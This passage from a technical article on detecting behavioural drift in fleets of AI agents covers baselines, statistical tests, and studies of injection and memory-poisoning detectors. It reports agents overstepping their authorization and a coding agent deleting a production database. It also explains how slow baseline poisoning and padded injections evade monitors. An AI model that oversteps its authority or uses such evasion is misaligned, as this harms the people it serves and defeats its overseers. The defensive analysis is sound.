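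Each baseline therefore needs a record of the policy, model version and prompt that produced it. The policy's hash is a better label than its version number, because two versions can contain the same rules. KYA's hash of the agent's definition could cover the prompt and the model's name. The record should also include the provider's exact model version, if the provider reveals it. AWS similarly advises companies to re-evaluate agents after changes to models, prompts or tools.

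The same principle applies to a declared purpose. TapPass' *Agent Observability. Health, Drift, Canary, Pacts* describes software that checks old calls against the pact in force when the agent made them, and ignores calls from before the first pact. Otherwise, tightening a pact today would turn calls that were allowed last month into violations.

If each baseline is tied strictly to one version, a company whose developers change the prompt every week will never complete a baseline that takes two weeks to collect. A staged release lets the company compare the old and new versions directly. While 100 hosts run the new version and 9,900 run the old one, both groups serve customers in the same season and use the same model. The company can write down in advance what should differ, such as the number of refunds above $500, and investigate any other difference. If the agents on the 100 hosts also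 stop looking up customers' orders, the new version has had an unintended effect.

### Finding the cause

A recent change may explain a sudden shift in behaviour. The April version of Sharif's draft requires a signed event for every deployment, including new code and new model versions. An abrupt shift with no such event before it raises an alert, because somebody may have replaced part of the agent without permission. But a model provider's internal changes create no event at the company that uses the model. Even when there is a matching event, it may be a coincidence, or an attacker may have waited for a deployment to hide a change.

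Fixed test requests, which the TapPass documentation on observability calls canary tests, can help operators tell whether the agent or its tasks have changed. In the TapPass example, the software sends the agent the same question every six hours and compares the result with a stored one. If results change across several repetitions, different customer requests can't be the reason, so the operator should check the model, prompt, policy and tools. If the results stay the same while the agent's behaviour in production changes, the tasks have probably changed, in which case replacing the model would be pointless. AWS calls a change in the requests *data drift* and a change in how inputs relate to outputs *concept drift*.

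The same shift on many hosts suggests a common cause, such as the model provider. But an upstream fault can affect hosts very unevenly, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's systems degraded some responses from its Claude models. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent short requests to servers configured for much longer ones. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

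Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the other, a compiler bug could remove the most likely next word from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

A customer's configuration hash would have stayed the same throughout. Comparing all hosts might not have helped much either, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many poor responses while others noticed nothing. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Neither of the other faults affected these platforms. An operator should therefore group hosts by model and serving platform, because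 an average over all hosts could hide a severe problem in one group.

The timing was misleading too. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, 24 days after the routing fault began, so the most recent change had worsened an existing problem. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the complaints even to that change. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that recovers this way may still issue the right refund, and the only sign of trouble might be that it takes more steps.

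### Slow change and poisoned baselines

Normal behaviour changes as products, customers and staff change. AWS warns that if nobody updates the baseline, every day will eventually look abnormal. It recommends a rolling baseline, elsewhere called a "living baseline", which adds recent data and drops old data. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

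An attacker can exploit a rolling baseline by changing the agent's behaviour slowly, which is known as *baseline poisoning*. Suppose the monitor raises an alert when the average refund is more than 10% above the previous week's. An attacker who raises the average by 9% a week can take it from $60 to about $475 in 24 weeks without triggering an alert. The same drift can happen without an attacker, for example if staff keep adding small exceptions to the prompt.

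AEBA addresses this with two baselines. The short-term baseline rolls forward, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and the long-term baseline covers 90 days. The software must compare behaviour with both and treat a significant difference between the two baselines as a warning. In the refund example, a monitor that also applied the 10% limit to the original $60 would raise an alert in the second week.

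This works reliably only if the long-term reference stays fixed. The draft contrasts that reference with the rolling baseline but doesn't specify whether its 90-day window also moves forward. If it does, an attacker who raises refunds by 1% a week stays about 7% above the 90-day average and never triggers the alert. The attacker would need 70 weeks to double the average, so even a moving reference slows the attack considerably.

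Peer comparison gives further protection, since an attacker who controls one refund agent can't easily change the behaviour of a hundred others. AEBA also forbids telling agents the thresholds, and recommends varying them at random so that a compromised agent can't learn to stay just below them. Its signed event chain makes it harder to insert false records into the baseline. The policy sets the outer limit, since a working $500 ceiling blocks a $600 refund even if an attacker has slowly shifted the baseline.

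### Who may approve a new normal

A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated, and somebody has to decide whether to replace it. A TapPass alert would show the expected and current values, link to a replay of the agent's actions, and suggest three responses for an operator to choose from: evaluating the agent again, tightening the policy or accepting the change as normal. The monitoring service that AWS recommends updates its baselines automatically, so a gradual change can become part of the baseline without anyone approving or noticing it.

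Quadri rejects automatically adjusting KYA's risk scoring after an incident, because a false alarm could silently weaken the controls. The same reasoning applies to baselines. Short-term patterns such as busy hours can be updated automatically, as long as the long-term reference changes only when a person approves it.

One operator's approval isn't enough for changes that make dangerous behaviour look normal. The developer who caused the shift has a reason to call it harmless, and an operator with many alerts has a reason to clear them. For a rise in refund amounts, the company could require approval from both the agent's business owner and someone in security. Both should see the original baseline as well as the latest one, because eleven approved increases of 20% would take the average refund from $60 to about $446, although each one might look reasonable.

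An approval should apply only to the behaviour the reviewers examined. If they accept higher refunds because of a faulty product, the monitor should still report a change in who receives them. The approval could end when the company has replaced the product.

### Automatic response

TapPass would leave the response to an operator and puts automatic repair outside the drift monitor's scope. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* argues for automatic containment when an anomaly is severe enough, because an agent may otherwise continue for hours before a person intervenes. If the refund agent issues 60 refunds a minute at $500 each, a 20-minute wait for an operator costs $600,000.

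AWS recommends this order:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and unfinished operations.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a rule that denies everything.
3. Tell dependent systems to switch to a safe alternative.

Stopping only the process would leave the credentials valid, so somebody could restart the agent with the same access. AWS saves the evidence first because investigators may need it, but the agent keeps its access while this happens. If the agent can move money quickly, the company should set a short time limit for saving the evidence. AWS also recommends requiring several people to authorise the agent's return and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

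Unusual behaviour is often legitimate, which is a reason not to respond to it automatically. If a product turns out to be dangerous, for example, refunds will rise sharply just when customers most need them. An attacker could also send strange requests to make the monitor shut down a healthy agent. A model update could trigger the same alert on all 10,000 hosts and stop the whole service. KYA leaves its running score of past misbehaviour out of its checks on individual actions, so that earlier alerts can't lead it to block legitimate actions.

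AWS advises investigating performance problems automatically, but sending behavioural changes to human review and escalating security problems immediately. A refund agent that contacts an unknown address should therefore prompt a faster response than one that starts writing longer replies.

The response can also be milder than a shutdown. The authority could send a version 18 policy requiring a person's approval for every refund above $100. The agent could still answer questions and pay smaller refunds while staff looked for the cause. The company could apply this restriction automatically to a few hosts and require an operator's decision before extending it to the rest. If thousands of hosts raised the same alert at once, the operator would have good reason to check the model provider first.

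## Measuring drift, and how well detectors perform

A drift monitor uses records of an agent's actions to determine whether the agent's behaviour has changed. Suppose the refund agent has four tools, for reading customer records, searching help pages, paying refunds and deleting records. The table compares its baseline with a later sample of 200 calls.

| Tool | Baseline share | Later share | Calls expected | Calls seen | Contribution to the PSI |
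|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 70% | 66% | 140 | 132 | 0.002 |
| Search | 25% | 20% | 50 | 40 | 0.011 |
| Refund | 4% | 4% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Delete | 1% | 10% | 2 | 20 | 0.207 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 200 | 200 | 0.22 |

The *population stability index* (PSI) is a measure that lenders use to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. For each tool, the monitor subtracts the baseline share *b* from the later share *s* and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of *s/b*. The PSI is the sum over all tools:

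PSI = Σ (s − b) × ln(s / b)

For deletions, this gives 0.09 × ln 10, or about 0.207. No tool can lower the total, because when a tool's share falls, the difference and the logarithm are both negative, so their product is positive.

Common rules of thumb treat a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25 as the threshold for a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls anything above 0.2 significant. A PSI of 0.22 would therefore count as significant under the second threshold but only moderate under the first.

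Neither rule accounts for sample size. The 2023 review cites work showing that the proper threshold falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of categories. With 200 calls, four tools and a large baseline, the PSI would exceed roughly 0.04 by chance only one time in 20, so 0.22 is strong evidence of a change. With 20 calls, the corresponding threshold is roughly 0.4, so 0.22 would be weak evidence.

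The formula is also undefined when the agent uses a tool that is missing from the baseline, because *b* is then zero. Programs usually replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result. A new tool with 1% of the calls adds about 0.05 if the program uses 0.01%, but only about 0.02 if it uses 0.1%.

### How one number can hide the deletions

Suppose the agent had instead started searching more, with 48% reads, 47% searches and the usual refunds and deletions. The PSI would again be 0.22. An operator who saw only that number couldn't tell a change in how the agent looks things up from a tenfold rise in deletions. If the monitor grouped refunds and deletions as "changes to data", the PSI in the original example would drop to 0.11.

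Testing deletions separately gives a much clearer result. If each call had a 1% chance of being a deletion, the chance of 20 or more in 200 calls would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Even seven or more would occur in only 0.4% of samples.

A threshold of seven is too low for a company with 10,000 hosts, though, because it would produce about 43 false alarms each time the company checked them all. A threshold of 12 would produce, on average, one false alarm in about 100 rounds of checks, and would still nearly always catch an agent whose deletions had risen to 10%.

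These figures assume that calls are independent, but they often aren't. A single customer's request to erase an account might cause all 20 deletions. Counting sessions that contain a deletion, rather than deletions, avoids most of this problem.

An earlier design by TapPass has a stronger form of the same fault. It compares an agent's last seven days with the previous 30 and combines eight signals into a score from 0 to 100, where anything up to 20 counts as stable. TapPass gives tool use a weight of 10% and measures it by Jaccard distance, the share of items that appear in only one of two sets. The refund agent used the same four tools in both periods, so its distance is zero and the extra deletions add nothing. If the score is a simple weighted sum, even replacing every tool would add only ten points.

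Comparing shares wouldn't have helped much at that weight. TapPass uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related to the PSI, to measure changes in the sensitivity of an agent's data. Applying it to the tool calls here would add less than two points to the score. The score could still rise for other reasons, such as the policy blocking many of the deletions.

TapPass also raises separate alerts for a few changes, such as a new model appearing, regardless of the total score. None of these alerts covers the number of calls to a tool, but using separate alerts is sound, and dangerous actions such as deletions deserve their own. TapPass plans a later drift monitor that watches the mix of tool calls and has configurable thresholds, so an operator may be able to set one for deletions.

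### Testing again and again

A monitor repeats its test for as long as the agent runs. If it tests new data every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on data from pipelines that evaluate AI systems. The test compared a moving window of recent results with a baseline after every observation, at the usual 5% significance level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. Some of its apparent detections came before the drift had started. A standard alternative with a calibrated threshold limited false alarms but missed a subtle change.

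A *sequential test* allows a monitor to look at the data as often as it likes. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every call, at odds that are fair if deletions still make up 1% of calls. A gambler who suspects that the rate has risen to 10% can bet as follows:

- At each deletion, the money grows tenfold (10% divided by 1%).
- At every other call, it shrinks to 0.909 of its value (90% divided by 99%).

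If the agent hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909, which is exactly 1 before rounding, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is then at most one in 20. The monitor can therefore check after every call and raise an alarm at $20, with a total false-alarm chance of at most 5%.

If deletions rise to 10%, the money reaches $20 after about 27 calls on average. Raising the threshold to $1 million cuts the chance of a false alarm to one in a million, and the alarm still comes after about 100 calls. A smaller change takes much longer to detect. If deletions only double, to 2%, a gambler who bets on exactly that change needs about 3,600 calls to reach $1 million.

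A gambler who bets through a long run of ordinary calls loses almost all their money. If deletions rise to 10% only after 1,000 ordinary calls, the gambler needs about 500 more calls to win back the losses and reach $20. Monitors can avoid this delay by continually starting new bets. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes detectors that do this.

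A monitor that keeps starting new bets will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee becomes a limit on how often that happens on average. With a threshold of $1 million, false alarms will be at least a million calls apart on average. Each host handles 100 refunds a day, and refunds make up 4% of its calls, so it makes 2,500 calls a day. The company's 10,000 hosts together make 25 million calls a day, so the company should expect up to 25 false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce that number but delay the true alarms, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to monitoring AI systems in use.

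The calculation also assumes that the baseline rate is exactly 1%. The baseline in TapPass's sample output contains 523 calls. If five of those were deletions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%. At 2.2%, the odds would favour the gambler even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

### Comparing an approved model with the current one

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models directly. The test requires only sending prompts and reading the answers, so it also works on a model behind a provider's interface.

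1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the approved model and the current one.
2. A program scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, bets on how the two models' scores will differ.
4. The auditor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 times the original stake.

The researchers tried the test on three open models, including Llama 3, by removing their safety training and saving ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When the researchers compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

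The auditor can also set a tolerance, so that small differences don't cause an alarm. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the amount by which adding a few examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's scores. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples.

This is a good way for an agent operator to check whether a provider has changed a model. The operator has to save enough answers from the approved model in advance, in case the provider withdraws it. Someone also has to write a scoring program, which is easier for toxicity than for deception. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that alters the model's behaviour only when a rare phrase appears. The 5% limit applies to one continuous test, so an operator who starts a new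 test every week takes on a new 5% risk each time.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if bad sessions are rare. Suppose the company's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day, of which ten are bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It raises about 1,000 false alerts a day and fewer than ten true ones.

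| Bad sessions among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. The share of alerts that are true, called *precision*, depends on how common bad sessions are. If π is the share of bad sessions, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

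precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

At five minutes per alert, staff would spend 84 hours a day checking alerts to find nine or ten bad sessions. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half the alerts to be true. Alerting only when two detectors flag the same session would nearly achieve that if their errors were independent. But a harmless but unusual session, such as a customer returning 40 items, may well trigger both.

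Published results often come from data in which bad sessions are common. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 runs in one test were failures, and at least 97% of the flags were correct. The paper notes that no real deployment fails so often and that, at realistic failure rates, most flags would be false. It also found that detection was less accurate when the baseline predated a change in the agent's settings. Recording a new baseline restored the accuracy, which supports tying each baseline to a version of the agent.

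### Detecting hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests several detectors of prompt injection, which read the record of a finished session and decide whether planted instructions had taken over the agent. In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper reviews, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data.

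The researchers trained all of these detectors except AlignmentCheck on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions from areas such as banking and email. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that instructs a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. The table shows results on AgentDrift sessions held out of training. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

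| What the detector uses | AUROC | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and simple features such as session length | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| The order of tool calls, plus the simple features | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
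| The full text of the session | 0.999 | 76% | 0%, but possibly up to 0.4% | At least 77% |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.879 but would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only ten in 100,000 sessions were attacked, the detector that uses the order of calls would raise about 4,500 false alerts a day and catch seven attacks.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. The detector based on tool counts had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% when all of them were difficult cases.

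The detector that reads the full text raised no false alarms in 825 harmless sessions. That is too few sessions to show that it would work for the refund company, because its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would mean 400 false alarms a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of some tools to imitate an agent that has received new ones. As the share of familiar tools fell from 100% to zero, the AUROC of the detector that uses the order of calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A simpler detector that ignored tool names kept an AUROC of 0.830. The order-based detector lost its advantage once about half the tool calls were to unfamiliar tools. When the researchers also hid tool names at random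 during training, the order-based detector's false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level on AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recorded sessions from five AI models, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detectors reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. The detector that reads the full text had apparently learned the peculiarities of each dataset. In AgentDojo, for instance, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless sessions.

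AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of about 0.93. Judging whether an action serves the user's request seems to carry over to new settings better than recognising patterns in the data. But if only 2% of sessions were attacked, AlignmentCheck's precision would be 9.6% with Llama 3.3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, so most of its alerts would be false alarms.

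Some of the features are also easy to manipulate. The detector based on tool counts relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, so adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks it caught from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

Thresholds can fail to carry over between models too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports rules for detecting drift in long dialogues, tuned on GPT-4o-mini. When the rules were applied unchanged to two other models, one rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on the first model and 1 of 18 on the second. Another rule detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. An operator who changes an agent's model should therefore retest the monitor as well as the agent.

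### Poisoned memories

Many agents save notes from earlier tasks and retrieve them later. If an attacker plants a false note, such as a new payment address, it can affect every later task in which the agent retrieves it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting change in the agent's actions memory drift and tries to identify the note responsible.

The most direct method is to run the task twice, once with the original note and once after a language model has removed the suspicious part. If the agent behaves differently, the note caused the difference. This is too slow for every note while a customer waits, so DriftGuard does the paired runs in advance, three times for each note. It records whether the cleaned version changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or allowed the task to succeed. A smaller model then learns to predict these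 results before the agent acts.

Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard on three collections of poisoned memories, with three models running the agents. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it found 48% to 73% of the harmful notes. The best alternative, Claude Opus 5 with a few examples in its prompt, found 33% to 56%. In the hardest case, fewer than 3% of the notes were harmful, which implies about eight false alarms for every harmful note found.

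False alarms do less damage here because DriftGuard automatically rewrites a suspicious note instead of asking a person to investigate. In a separate test with three kinds of attack on three benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. The agents also completed more of their tasks, and the defence added about 1.5 seconds per task. But task success collapsed when the researchers set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every note.

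DriftGuard examines one note at a time, so it can miss several notes that look harmless but are dangerous in combination. It compares an agent with a cleaned-up version of the same task rather than with the agent's past, so it could find a poisoned note even if the agent has used it since its first day and has no unpoisoned past to compare with.

### Prompts that resemble past mistakes

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) addresses what it calls persona drift, in which a coding agent gradually forgets its user's instructions or repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out. But the software scores the user's prompts, not the agent's actions. It compares each prompt with short descriptions of good and bad working habits, and if the prompt is closer to the bad ones, it adds a warning to the agent's context.

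On 100 prompts that Wang wrote, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.92 as Wang improved the method. The last gain, from 0.84 to 0.92, came from adding descriptions based on prompts that the software had misclassified in the same test, so 0.92 overstates how well the method would do on new prompts. For prompts from real sessions, Wang reports 0.83 in the paper's summary, but writes in the section on that test that the numbers will follow later.

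Wang also tested whether the warnings changed how six AI models responded to 20 risky prompts. Their average score for safe behaviour rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, which could easily be chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved more clearly, from 0.80 to 0.87, but it was one of four behaviours tested, and testing several makes it more likely that one will improve by chance.

The most practical finding comes from Wang's own use of the software. Many false alerts came from notices that the coding program inserted automatically, not from the user's text. Filtering out these notices removed an estimated 80% of false alerts. This estimate doesn't show how often false alerts occur, but a test on written prompts would not have revealed this source of them.

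A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running a monitor for several weeks without acting on the alerts and having staff judge a random sample of them. Staff can estimate how much the monitor misses by planting bad sessions, such as ones that issue refunds to test accounts, and counting how many it flags.

### Overstepping without any drift

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use "drift" in yet another sense. They built 648 tasks that involved no attacker. An agent could complete each task within its authority, but an unauthorised shortcut looked useful. For example, an agent asked to write a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background.

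Across 13 models, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped ranged from 3% to 61%. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since in 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without it. But a person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 14, so some tasks may have been unfair. The researchers also chose the tasks for their tempting shortcuts, so the figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

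Collecting too much data was the most common problem, usually in the first half of a task. Attempts to do more than the user asked came later. When one model used a framework that makes the agent plan before it acts, its rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%. This was a bad tradeoff, because among the runs without overstepping, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. A monitor that counted only violations would have shown a large improvement but not the drop in completed tasks.

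When Cao and colleagues repeated the tests four times, each model's rate of overstepping varied by less than two percentage points. Behavior this steady isn't drift as defined for the refund agent. Comparing the agent with its own past therefore wouldn't reveal the overstepping, but a rule that blocks access to the mailbox would stop it.

TapPass plans to follow many copies of a deployed agent over time and compare them with an approved baseline. None of these experiments did this. Richter and colleagues come closest, with a fixed reference and a limit on false alarms, but they tested models' answers to prompts rather than agents' actions. The experiments still show that a fleet monitor will need strict thresholds, local testing, and retesting whenever the tools or the model change.

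### What these detectors miss

In the worked example, refunds stayed at exactly 4% of calls. The PSI would have been the same if all eight refunds had gone to a thief. A detector can find such refunds only if it examines the right detail, such as who receives the money, and an attacker can make that detail look normal too by spreading the payments over many accounts.

Rare tasks cause false alarms. If the company deletes old customer records once a year, the agent's deletions will rise sharply that day and trigger an alert. Operators who expect this will dismiss the alert, so an attacker could delete other records on the same day. The company could give the monitor a list of the records due for deletion and have it report any other deletions.

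A new agent has too little history for a sensitive test. If it makes no deletions in its first 100 calls, its true deletion rate could still be as high as 3%, three times the established agents' rate. The company could borrow a baseline from similar agents, or require a person to approve deletions until the agent has made a few thousand calls.

Statistical tests also need several harmful actions before they can raise an alarm. With the $1 million threshold, an agent whose deletions had risen to 10% would delete about ten records before the alarm. That may be acceptable if the company can restore them. But the coding agent at PocketOS destroyed the production database and its backups with a single call, and comparing tool-call rates could not have stopped that call. A company has to prevent such actions with a rule at the enforcement point.
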